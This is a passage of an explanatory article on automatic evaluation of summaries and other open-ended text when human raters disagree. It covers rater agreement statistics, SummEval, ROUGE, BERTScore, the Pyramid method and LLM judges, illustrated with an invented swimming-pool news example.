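# Automatic evaluation of summaries and other open-ended text when human raters disagree

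## What does it mean to score open-ended text automatically?

Automatic text evaluation uses a computer program to judge how good a piece of writing is. Developers of systems that summarise, translate, converse or tell stories depend on it because each new version may produce thousands of texts, and paying people to read them all would cost too much. The program may be a formula that counts the words two texts share, or a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In both cases its scores stand in for the opinion of human readers, so researchers test the program by comparing its scores with ratings from people. This test is less straightforward when the people disagree with one another, as they often do about summaries, stories and advice.

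An invented case shows the difficulty. A local newspaper reports that the town council voted six to five to close the public swimming pool in March. Repairs would have cost $4 million. Some 2,300 residents had signed a petition to keep the pool open, and the 140 children in its swimming club will have to train in another town, twelve miles away. Two systems summarise the article:

- Summary A: "The council voted six to five to close the town's swimming pool in March, rather than spend $4 million on repairs."
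- Summary B: "The town's swimming pool will close in March despite a petition from 2,300 residents, and the 140 children in its club will have to train twelve miles away."

Both summaries are fluent, and most careful readers would call both accurate, but they have little in common beyond the closure. Three raters score each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it conveys the important points. Ana follows the council's budget, Carla has a daughter in the swimming club, and Ben has no stake in the matter.

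| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.67 |
| Summary B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.00 |

### What makes a task open-ended

A task is open-ended when many different outputs would be acceptable. *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) traces this variety to two sources. People in the same situation may want to convey different things, and each of those things can be worded in many ways. Summaries A and B differ in what they convey, while a paraphrase of A would differ from A only in its wording.

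Tasks vary in how open-ended they are. Giulianelli and colleagues studied four tasks with datasets containing at least five human-written texts per input, and measured how much pairs of those texts differed in words, grammar and meaning. Translations of the same sentence were similar, as were simplifications, because the writer has to preserve the content. Replies in open conversation differed most on all three measures. Stories varied almost as much as conversation in words and meaning, but little in grammar. Summarising was not among the four tasks, but the swimming-pool case suggests that it falls somewhere in the middle, because the article limits what a summary may state but the writer can choose which facts to include.

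In classification, by contrast, every person and every system chooses from the same list of answers, such as politics, sport or business for the topic of an article, so two answers either match or they don't. People still disagree about classification. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts that there is a single correct label for questions such as whether an image contains a bird, but doubts that there is one for whether a comment is toxic. The shared list makes such disagreement easy to record as a count of votes for each answer.

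There is no such list of possible summaries. There is one for ratings of a summary, namely the numbers 1 to 5, and it is easy to confuse the two. A count of the scores for A shows how three readers took A. It holds no information about a third summary that nobody has scored. (Summarising sources that contradict each other, such as the film reviews that Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, work with, is a different problem from raters disagreeing about a summary.)

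### Three ways to score a summary

The oldest way to score open-ended text is to ask people. A rater reads the article and the summary and gives a score, or reads two summaries and picks the better one. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) treats human judgement as the gold standard for generated text, but notes that a score on a scale doesn't show why the rater gave it. For example, Carla's 2 for Summary A doesn't show that she missed the children.

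A reference-based metric replaces the rater with a formula that scores a system's summary by its similarity to a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE, one of the most common, counts the words and phrases that the two share. Suppose the newspaper's editor writes a reference about the vote and the repair bill. Summary A will score well and B badly, and the order would probably reverse if the editor had written about the petition and the swimming club. References are also expensive, especially in specialised fields, so *LLM-ReSum* (2026) concentrates on reference-free methods, which score a summary directly against its source.

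An LLM judge is a language model that receives the article, the summary and an instruction, and returns a score or names the better of two summaries. It needs no reference, and a developer can change the criterion by rewriting the instruction. Researchers have to find out whether a 4 from the judge means the same thing as a 4 from Ben.

### Testing the test

Meta-evaluation is the evaluation of evaluation methods. The usual procedure appears in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), a study of LLM judges in software engineering. People and the metric score the same outputs, and the researcher computes a correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together. Researchers use human scores for this comparison because they have nothing better. As *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT* (2025) points out, a generated answer comes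 with no ground truth to check it against.

A standard correlation requires one human rating per item (here, a summary together with its article), so researchers combine the ratings for each item into a "gold label", usually the majority vote or the mean. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe the same practice for LLM judges in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. The evaluator reduces several people's ratings of each item to one and treats a high rate of agreement with that rating as good performance. The word "gold" overstates the quality of these labels. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, call them proxies and observe that anyone who had the true value for every item would not need raters.

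In the swimming-pool case, a majority vote produces no score for either summary, because each summary received three different scores. Ana prefers A, Carla prefers B and Ben has no preference. B's mean score is a third of a point higher than A's only because Carla's preference is one point stronger than Ana's. Judged against the means, a metric that ranked A first would be wrong, although it would agree with as many raters as a metric that ranked B first.

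The alternative to a gold label is to keep the human rating distribution, the share of raters who chose each score. For Summary A, that is one third each on 2, 4 and 5. A distribution used as the target for a system to predict is called a soft label. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, give an example from a sarcasm dataset, in which four people rated a reply 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a six-point scale. The soft label puts a half on 1 and a quarter each on 2 and 3. The mean would be 1.75, a score that nobody gave. Means also hide differences between items. A summary that Ana, Ben and Carla all scored 4 would have the same gold label as Summary B, on which they disagree.

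A distribution of ratings also has limits. With three raters, each proportion can change only in steps of a third, and Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, cite work showing that capturing disagreement properly takes many ratings per item. A distribution also doesn't record who gave each rating, so readers can't tell from it whether the person who liked text A best also liked text B least.

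### Why raters disagree, and which disagreement to keep

A distribution preserves carelessness as faithfully as it preserves opinion. An evaluator who wants to keep disagreement has to ask where it came from.

Mistakes are the easiest case to decide. If Ben skims the article, overlooks the repair bill and marks Summary A down for inventing it, his score should be discarded. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that training, clearer guidelines and better interfaces can often reduce such errors, whereas genuine variation "cannot and should not be eliminated". Detecting a mistake is harder than deciding what to do about it. One method is to ask the same person again later, but Harvey and colleagues report that only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of natural language processing (NLP) research, did so. Xu and Jurgens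 (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a finding that raters answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time across four tasks.

A rater may also change an answer because both answers seem equally fair. Ben may think that 3 and 4 are equally fair scores for Summary B and pick whichever comes to mind. Guerdan and colleagues treat this as a separate cause of variation. A rater who finds both yes and no reasonable has a response set containing both, but the form may allow only one. Two such raters can hold the same opinion and appear to disagree. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic reasoning in online comments, offers some evidence of how much this affects agreement. Its raters gave exactly the same answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed their differences, corrected errors and marked the cases where they accepted the other answer as equally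 correct. With those cases counted as agreement, the raters agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. The evaluator should remove this kind of disagreement by letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, and should keep the information that some items have more than one reasonable rating.

A vague criterion needs a different fix, which is to rewrite the instruction. If the instruction had been to rate "quality", Ana might have scored coverage while Ben scored grammar. Punishing the raters doesn't help, though Harvey and colleagues cite a study of managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of people. Rewriting can also go too far. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of researchers who classified television shows by violence. They were so intent on agreement that their raters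 put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. Kraus and Kroll count "What is a good meeting summary?" among the questions that no set of rules can fully answer.

Raters sometimes disagree because the item itself is unclear. In Summary A, "voted six to five to close the town's swimming pool in March" could give the date of the closure or of the vote, and a rater who took March as the date of the vote might mark it as an error. Harvey and colleagues suggest reprocessing or filtering out items that lack the information a rater needs, while Plank counts ambiguity as part of the variation worth preserving and objects that filtering wastes data. For summaries, the right response seems to depend on where the gap is. If the raters received the article with a paragraph missing, the evaluator should restore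 the paragraph. If the summary itself is unclear, future readers will have the same trouble with it, so the disagreement is useful information about the summary.

Ana and Carla have both read the article correctly but want different things from it, so no extra information would reconcile them. Khurana and colleagues use this to distinguish polyphony, where several perspectives on the input are valid, from ambiguity, where something is missing from the input. Such differences are common in open-ended text. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged pairs of chatbot answers, and found that preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these cases and attributed 38% and 44% respectively to the length of the answers, 20% and 32% to format, and about a fifth in each to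 an unclear request. A case could have several causes. They inferred these causes from the texts without asking the raters, and the texts were not summaries, but a summariser also has to decide on length and level of detail.

Whether an evaluator should keep such disagreement depends on what the scores are for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish a prescriptive approach, in which raters apply the one view set out in the guidelines, from a descriptive approach, which encourages raters to give their own views. If the newspaper has a house rule that every summary must give the decision and its cost, Carla failed to apply it when she gave Summary A a 2. But if the newspaper wants to know how its readers will receive the summary, her 2 is part of the answer, and averaging the scores would discard information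 the editor wanted.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually report how far their raters agreed, and the raw percentage is a poor guide, because people who answer at random will also agree some of the time. Agreement coefficients correct for this. A widely used one is Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

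where the expected disagreement is what chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at the level of chance gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative value. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8.

In Krippendorff's smallest example, two people, Meg and Owen, answer a yes/no question about ten items. Meg says yes to two items and Owen to four. They both say yes to one item, both say no to five, and differ on the other four, so the observed disagreement is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. The expected disagreement is the chance that two answers drawn at random from all twenty, fourteen noes and six yeses, differ. That is (2 × 14 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.442 = 0.095. Meg and Owen agree on six of the ten items, but this is barely better than chance because both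 mostly answer no.

For numerical scores such as 1 to 5, alpha can weight each disagreement by the square of its size, so that a 5 against a 2 counts nine times as much as a 5 against a 4. For the swimming-pool scores, this gives an observed disagreement of 3.33, an expected disagreement of 2.73, and an alpha of −0.22. Two items are far too few for a real study, but they can illustrate how alpha depends on the items being scored. If we add a third summary so bad that all three raters give it a 1, alpha rises to 0.61, although Ana and Carla disagree about A and B as much as before. Alpha is high when the differences between items are large compared with the differences between raters, so a set of uniformly good summaries tends to produce a low value even if every rater was careful.

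Alpha also does not identify the cause of a disagreement, and a high value does not prove that the ratings are right, because raters can share a misreading, as Harvey and colleagues stress. Sorting disagreements by cause takes human judgement, which also varies. Three members of Zhang's team independently assigned causes to fifty further cases from each dataset. Their agreement, measured with a version of alpha that gives partial credit for overlapping answers, was 0.68 for one dataset and 0.62 for the other.

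## How much do people disagree about summaries, and why?

Ana and Carla disagreed about which facts belonged in the summary. Rath, Resnick and Savage (1961), in *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences*, measured this kind of disagreement by asking people to make an abstract out of an article's most representative sentences. They compared people's choices with those of computer programs that relied on the article's most frequent words. The programs all chose nearly the same sentences. The people varied considerably more, though less than if they had chosen at random, and their choices had very little in common with the programs'.

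*Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries* (Passonneau and Nenkova, 2003) reports a study in which six people each chose 20 sentences from each of ten *Scientific American* articles. On average, all six agreed on only 1.6 of the 20 sentences, or 8%. When people chose again later, they agreed with their own earlier choices only 55% of the time.

The 8% makes the disagreement look greater than it was, because a single dissenter is enough to exclude a sentence. If each sentence on one person's list had an independent 60% chance of appearing on each of the other five lists, all six lists would share only about 8% of their sentences (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). Passonneau and Nenkova also call the measure very conservative because it required an exact match. Two people who picked different sentences reporting the same fact would have counted as disagreeing.

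The 55% is harder to explain away, because people with settled views about what mattered in each article should have made most of the same choices again. Some of the disagreement between people must therefore have come from each person's own inconsistency. *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences* (Resnick, 1961) suggested that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences rather than a single correct one. If so, a person who chose differently the second time was like Ben hesitating between a 3 and a 4, although carelessness could also have produced the 55%.

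Modern studies of content selection also find moderate agreement. In *Artemis* (2020), five judges marked the sentences in each document that belonged in a summary. Each document had an average of 6.5 sentences that at least one judge selected, but only 2.8 that two or more selected. Overall alpha was 0.46. For ten of the documents, the study also compared the selections of four developers who had worked on the method and its guidelines with those of five judges trained to apply it. Agreement between the two groups was 0.43, measured with kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance.

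Agreement also depends on the length of the summary. Passonneau and Nenkova cite a study in which people agreed well when the summary had to be very short and less well when it could be longer. The participants seemed to agree on the most important information (Ana, Ben and Carla would all mention that the pool is closing) but differ over the rest, which is also why different people write different summaries.

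### SummEval and its second round

A rater who scores a finished summary doesn't have to choose its content, but still has to decide whether someone else chose well. The best-known collection of such scores comes from Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*. They took 100 news articles and had 16 systems summarise each one, which gave 1,600 summaries. Raters scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

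- Coherence: the sentences build into a well-organised whole.
- Consistency: the article supports every statement in the summary.
- Fluency: the individual sentences are grammatical and well formatted.
- Relevance: the summary includes only important information from the article.

Three experts and five crowd workers, recruited online, scored each summary. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarisation and the third had written about it in an undergraduate thesis. The raters saw the article with five summaries at a time, always including the reference summary, so that each set of summaries had a common point of comparison.

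The experts' first scores had an alpha of 0.413, well below the usual minimum of 0.667. The crowd workers agreed slightly more, at 0.492, but their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the workers let their general impression of a summary influence all four scores. For example, one summary was factually correct but contained the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it an average of 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. A shared habit like this can raise agreement without making the scores more accurate.

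The experts then did a second round, in which they could see one another's first scores. If one expert's score was more than two points away from another's, and the other two were within a point of each other, the first expert had to check their score. All three rechecked any other gap of more than two points. Alpha rose to 0.713. The experts still disagreed most about relevance and coherence, which Fabbri and colleagues attribute to the subjectivity of these criteria.

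In the swimming-pool case, this rule would single out Carla. Her 2 for Summary A is three points below Ana's 5, while Ana and Ben are only a point apart. Carla would have to reconsider her score, knowing that Ana and Ben both liked the summary. She had read the article correctly and wanted the children mentioned, so the review would only pressure her to agree with them. It would correct a mistake only if she had misread the article.

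Suppose she does, and changes her 2 to a 4. If we include the very bad third summary, which all three raters scored 1, her change raises alpha from 0.61 to 0.84. Changing one score out of nine turns data that many researchers would reject into data they would rely on. The effect is so large because the rule applies to the widest gaps between raters, which count most towards alpha.

Fabbri and colleagues recognised that the procedure could pull scores towards the first-round average, and encouraged the experts to remain critical and discuss contested cases. They said they wanted to correct obvious mistakes, and some of the increase in agreement must have come from those corrections, but the coefficient can't show how much. Anyone who tests a metric against the second-round scores is therefore probably using data with less disagreement than the experts started with, and some of the lost disagreement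 may have been genuine differences of opinion.

### Does low agreement mean poor data?

In 2019 Amidei and colleagues argued that low agreement in studies of generated text may reflect differences in how people interpret language, which no procedure can entirely remove. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) summarise this argument in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*. Amidei and colleagues recommended that researchers report correlations between raters alongside agreement.

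Correlation and alpha can differ widely on the same scores. Suppose a lenient rater gives three summaries 5, 4 and 3, and a strict rater gives them 3, 2 and 1. The correlation is perfect, because the raters put the summaries in the same order with the same gaps between them, but alpha is 0. The low alpha here reflects a difference in strictness, and the scores can still be used to rank the summaries. For the swimming-pool scores, correlation would also show disagreement, because Ana and Carla put the two summaries in opposite orders.

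Hirota and colleagues found something similar among experts who scored about 300 product ideas written by language models. Alpha was often close to zero and sometimes negative, partly because some experts were much stricter than others. The experts agreed more about which ideas belonged in the better half, so the researchers concluded that the disagreement was systematic and not just noise. But this comparison somewhat overstates the improvement in agreement. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of ideas on both experts' lists by the number on either. Two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would score about a third on this measure and about zero on alpha.

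The opposing view is that much disagreement comes from poor instructions and untrained raters, so researchers can and should remove it. Kraus and Kroll recommend training, practice rounds, short tasks and small pilot studies, then checking whether a clearer task would have prevented each disagreement. Several studies of summaries have reported much higher agreement than SummEval's first round. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) reports alphas from 0.68 to 0.84 across seven criteria, with the lowest for how well a meeting summary suited the reader's level of knowledge and the highest for factual accuracy. Two studies of customer review summaries, *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) and *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), used two rounds of rating, as SummEval did, and agreement rose in the second round of both.

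| Study | Material summarised | Alpha, first round | Alpha, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabbri and colleagues | News articles | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| *One Prompt To Rule Them All* | Customer reviews | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* | Customer reviews and product details | 0.70 | 0.86 |

These results show that low agreement isn't inevitable, but not that all the first-round disagreement was error. *LLMs as Architects and Critics* attributes the improved agreement on relevance to fuller guidelines that standardised how raters assessed importance. Ana and Carla would also agree more if the newspaper's guidelines ranked the cost of repairs above the swimming club, but only because they had stopped giving their own views.

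Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *SNAC*, offer some of the best evidence on how much a better task can improve agreement. When three experienced crowd workers rated the overall coherence of 100 computer-generated book summaries from 1 to 5, alpha was only 0.19. The researchers then had raters go through each summary a few sentences at a time and mark specific errors, such as a character who appears without introduction or an abrupt change of scene. They trained a new group of crowd workers for this task by comparing their answers with those of experts and giving them individual feedback. On whether a passage contained any coherence error, alpha was 0.69 for the workers and 0.90 for the experts.

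One problem with the original task was that raters seem to have answered a different question from the one the researchers asked. Their overall scores for coherence followed the number of language errors, such as bad grammar and repetition, more closely than the number of coherence errors. More precise questions helped, but more for some kinds of error than others. When Goyal and colleagues checked whether the workers had marked the same words, alpha was 0.69 for characters without an introduction and only 0.10 for events or objects that needed more explanation. Even after training, the workers had different ideas about how much a reader needs to know.

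Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. Low agreement is a good reason to look for a confusing question or a careless rater, and researchers who have looked have often found room for improvement. But low agreement alone isn't enough reason to discard the data. A higher agreement coefficient in the next round also doesn't prove that the data have improved, unless the researcher knows whether the raters corrected mistakes, adopted a rule or gave way to one another.

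### An agreement of 0.84

A large multilingual study appears to contradict the evidence that raters disagree. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 8,617 texts in six languages, including translations, headlines, answers to questions and 2,037 news summaries. Two people scored each text from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The agreement index was 0.84 overall and 0.78 for summaries. For summaries, it was 0.81 or 0.82 on informativeness, plausibility and faithfulness, but only 0.68 on clarity.

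This 0.84 is not comparable to SummEval's 0.41, because the two statistics measure different things. Alpha compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, given the scores they used. The index in Alam and colleagues' study compares the variance of the ratings with the largest variance the scale allows, as when one rater gives a 1 and the other a 5. If two raters ignored the summaries and each tossed a coin to choose between a 4 and a 5, their scores would never differ by more than one point on a scale that allows a difference of four. The index would therefore be above 0.9, even though alpha would be close to zero.

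Most of the scores in the study were high. Summaries averaged 4.25 out of 5, which left limited room for large gaps between ratings. Paraphrases had both the lowest average score, 3.84, and the lowest agreement, 0.73. Headlines averaged 4.41 and had the highest agreement, 0.89. The low agreement on the clarity of summaries is still notable because the other three criteria used the same raters, texts and index. The study doesn't establish that its raters agreed about which summaries were better than others.

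The right statistic also depends on what the researcher wants to evaluate. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) uses alpha for the reliability of scores on single summaries and split-half reliability for the ranking of systems. To calculate split-half reliability, the researcher divides the ratings into two independent groups and correlates the results. Rankings can be reliable even when individual scores aren't, because random differences tend to cancel out when a system's average covers many summaries. Fabbri and colleagues cite earlier work in which inconsistent ratings left the ranking of systems largely intact but made the ranking of individual summaries unstable. A developer choosing between two systems may therefore be able to accept an alpha that is too low for comparing two individual summaries.

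### When the labels on facts are wrong

Raters tend to agree most about factual accuracy, which they can check against the source. In both studies of review summaries, faithfulness to the source was among the criteria with the highest agreement. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, asked whether human labels for faithfulness mean what researchers assume. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence in it. Suppose a three-sentence summary of the newspaper article gets the vote and the cost right but says that 3,200 residents signed the petition, when 2,300 did. If each supported sentence scores 1 and each unsupported sentence scores 0, the strict rule takes the lowest score, so the summary fails. The mean is 0.67, and a rater going by overall impression might well pass it.

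Most benchmarks record only one human label for each summary, so the researchers had five language models label the sentences in four benchmarks. They then compared the human label for each summary with the minimum and the mean of its sentence labels. If the raters had followed the strict rule, the minimum should have correlated better with their labels. On two benchmarks, the mean correlated better for all five models, by as much as 0.12, and on the other two it correlated better for three of the five.

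Mistakes by the models could have produced the same pattern, because a single wrong 0 pulls the minimum down to 0 but has less effect on the mean. To check this, the researchers labelled 492 sentences themselves. The models' error rates ranged from 10% to 29%, which they calculated was low enough for the comparison to hold. But on one benchmark they had to set aside more than half of the sentences as unclear or fragments, so the evidence there is weaker.

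They also reviewed summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the benchmark. Of the 78 flagged sentences they reviewed, 61 were unsupported. The sample was small, and the reviewers were the researchers themselves. They couldn't see the models' answers, but their form covered only flagged sentences, so they could have worked out which ones the models had flagged.

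Under the strict rule, most of this disagreement is error rather than legitimate variation. In a further test on single sentences, people accepted a statement that sales-tax collection had increased by 40%, although according to the source it stood at 40%, compared with 32% a year earlier. That statement is false whatever a reader's priorities are. Some cases are more arguable, such as a sentence that described a disease as rare when the source didn't mention how common it was. A rater who knew the disease might reasonably have accepted it.

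Raters who show "averaging bias" may be missing false sentences, not noticing and forgiving them as the name suggests. A rater who applies the strict rule but overlooks half of all false sentences will pass half of the summaries that contain one and an eighth of those that contain three. The labels will then depend on the number of errors, much as they would if the rater were averaging. In other cases, whoever compiled the benchmark may have introduced the error. SummEval's experts scored consistency from 1 to 5, and 4 is a sensible score for a summary with one small error, but it becomes wrong if someone later converts it to a binary "faithful" label.

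An agreement coefficient would not reveal any of these problems, since raters who all miss the same wrong number agree perfectly.

### Inferring causes from ratings

A table of scores that identifies each rater can narrow down the causes of disagreement. If one rater scores every summary a point lower than everyone else does, that rater is probably stricter. If a rater scores the same summary differently a month later, settled differences of opinion don't explain all of the disagreement between raters. If some raters consistently prefer summaries about money and others prefer summaries about people, they probably want different things from a summary. Detecting this last pattern requires many summaries per rater, and readers can't see it if the researcher publishes only mean scores.

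No such pattern can explain a single score. To tell whether Carla's 2 for Summary A reflects a preference or a mistake, the evaluator needs more than the score, such as a comment or a marked passage. If Carla had marked "$4 million" as false, the evaluator could check the article and correct her. A comment that the summary left out the children would instead suggest that her score reflects a preference.

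## Why do comparisons with reference summaries mislead?

Lin estimated in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation would take more than 3,000 hours at the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of tests of summarisation systems sponsored by the US standards agency NIST. In 2004 Lin offered ROUGE as a less time-consuming method. It relies on the assumption that better summaries resemble the reference more, so the score also depends on whose reference the program uses.

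### One summary, two references

ROUGE-1, the simplest version of ROUGE, counts the words that a system's summary shares with the reference. A word that appears twice in both texts counts as two shared words, and a word that appears twice in one and once in the other counts as one. The program then calculates three numbers:

- Precision: shared words ÷ words in the system's summary.
- Recall: shared words ÷ words in the reference.
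- F1: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Precision is low when the summary contains much that the reference doesn't, and recall is low when the summary leaves out much of what the reference contains. F1 is high only when both are high. Lin's original formula was a form of recall, but later studies often report F1.

Suppose the newspaper's editor and deputy editor each write a reference for the swimming-pool article:

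- Editor: "The council voted six to five to close the pool in March because repairs would have cost $4 million."
- Deputy: "The town's pool will close in March although 2,300 residents signed a petition, and 140 children must train elsewhere."

Both references are accurate and both have 19 words. Summary A, about the vote and the repairs, has 21.

| Summary A compared with | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
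|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor's reference | 15 | 15 ÷ 21 = 0.71 | 15 ÷ 19 = 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Deputy's reference | 6 | 6 ÷ 21 = 0.29 | 6 ÷ 19 = 0.32 | 0.30 |

Changing the reference lowers Summary A's score by 0.45, or 45 points on the 0-to-100 scale that many papers use, even though its text stays the same. Summary B, about the petition and the children, scores 0.34 with the editor's reference and 0.64 with the deputy's, so the change also reverses the ranking of the two summaries.

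Other versions of ROUGE take word order into account. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with or without gaps. Lin compares the reference "police killed the gunman" with "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both share one pair of neighbouring words with the reference, so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score, while ROUGE-L gives 0.75 to the correct sentence and 0.5 to the wrong one. Taking word order into account doesn't help Summary A when the reference is about the petition.

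### Matching meanings instead of words

Counting shared words also lowers the scores of paraphrases. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". "Consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same but shares only one word with it, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0.25. "People like visiting places abroad" shares two words and gets 0.44.

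BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity, so "cost" in the editor's reference can match "spend" in Summary A. A language model, BERT in the original version, turns each word of both texts into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word as used in that sentence. The program measures how similar two embeddings are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. To calculate recall, it finds the most similar word in the summary for each word in the reference and averages those similarities. To calculate precision, it finds the most similar word in the reference for each word in the summary and averages those. F1 combines the two as before.

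This handles differences in wording but not in the choice of facts. Summary A doesn't mention the petition at all, but the program still has to pair "petition" in the deputy's reference with some word in A, and it counts whatever similarity it finds. As a result, BERTScore tends to stay within a narrow range. Its designers suggest rescaling it so that randomly paired sentences score about 0, which makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change how the systems rank.

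Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, measured how much of a summary's ROUGE score or BERTScore comes from information it shares with the reference. They used summaries in which experts had marked the phrases that expressed the same facts as phrases in the references. On average, matches between these phrases accounted for only 25% of the ROUGE-1 score and 15% of BERTScore. The 25% is an upper limit, because when ROUGE could pair words in several ways, Deutsch and Roth chose the most favourable pairing. Most of the remaining matches involved common words such as "the", or nouns that showed only that the two texts were about the same subject.

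In the swimming-pool example, Summary B shares eight words with the editor's reference: "the" (twice), "pool", "close", "in", "March", "have" and "to", but the only fact they share is the closure. The word "have", for example, comes from "would have cost" in one text and "will have to train" in the other.

### The Pyramid method

The markings that Deutsch and Roth used came from the Pyramid method, an early attempt to account for differences between writers in the score. Nenkova and Passonneau introduced it in 2004, and *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) describes it in full. Several people summarise the same material. Annotators then divide the summaries into content units, which are pieces of information no longer than a clause, and count different wordings of the same information as one unit. A unit's weight is the number of writers who included it.

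Suppose Dan, Ella, Femi and Grace each summarise the swimming-pool article:

| Content unit | Included by | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pool will close in March | All four | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| The council voted six to five | Dan, Ella, Femi | 3 | Yes | No |
| Repairs would have cost $4 million | Dan, Ella | 2 | Yes | No |
| 2,300 residents signed a petition | Femi, Grace | 2 | No | Yes |
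| 140 children will have to train twelve miles away | Grace | 1 | No | Yes |

An annotator adds up the weights of the units in a new summary and divides the total by the highest total possible with the same number of units. For three units, the highest total is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. Summary A totals 9 and scores 1. Summary B totals 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 and scores 0.78. A summary that mentioned the closure, the vote and the petition would also score 1, so the method, unlike a single reference, allows for several equally good summaries.

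This formula would give a perfect score to a summary that said only "The pool will close in March" (4 ÷ 4 = 1). Nenkova and colleagues also define a modified score, which divides by the best possible total for a summary with the average number of units in the writers' summaries. Dan, Ella, Femi and Grace each included three units, so the one-fact summary would score 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44.

Grace chose the same three facts as Summary B. If we score her summary against the other three writers', the closure and the vote each have a weight of 3, the repairs 2, the petition 1 and the children 0. She scores 4 out of a possible 8, or 0.5, although she made no mistake. A fact's weight is the number of writers who chose it, so a fact counts for little if it matters greatly to only one reader in four. Nenkova and colleagues assume that all the writers are equally good at summarising. Even if they are, their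 priorities need not be representative, and four parents from the swimming club would have produced different weights.

The pyramid method reduces the influence of any one writer. Nenkova and colleagues collected ten summaries for each of three sets of news articles and scored some of them against pyramids built from the others. When the pyramid contained only one person's summary, the score of the summary being evaluated could range from about 0.3 to 0.8, depending on who had written the one in the pyramid. The researchers then checked whether smaller pyramids ranked pairs of summaries the same way as pyramids built from nine summaries, treating scores less than 0.06 apart as equal. The results differed for 35% of pairs when the smaller pyramid used one writer and for 10% when it used five. With five writers, the order was almost never reversed.

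Teufel and van Halteren concluded that 20 to 30 writers were necessary. Nenkova and colleagues attribute this high number to a stricter test, which required nearly identical rankings and counted even tiny differences between scores. More writers make the score more stable but don't give a minority's priorities more weight.

The main obstacle is labour, because few developers could repeat the manual work for every new version of a system. At DUC 2005, a team at Columbia University built pyramids for 20 sets of articles, and 26 annotators then searched 27 summaries per set for the content units. Two people annotated each of six sets, which had between 88 and 171 units each. Agreement on which units a summary contained was moderate, with alphas from 0.49 to 0.68, though the resulting scores correlated at between 0.76 and 0.95.

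### What happens when the references change

Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, tested how far automatic metrics depend on the choice of reference. They used three datasets with several human-written summaries per document:

- SummEval has 11 references for each of its 100 news articles. One consists of highlights copied from the news website, and crowd workers wrote the other ten.
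- GUMSum has 48 documents from 12 genres, with five references each. Its writers followed detailed guidelines, which may explain why their summaries were more alike.
- DUC2004 has 489 news articles, most with four references of no more than 75 characters.

The researchers used four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both released in 2024, to generate summaries for all three datasets. For SummEval, they also had summaries from the 16 older systems that Fabbri and colleagues' experts had rated.

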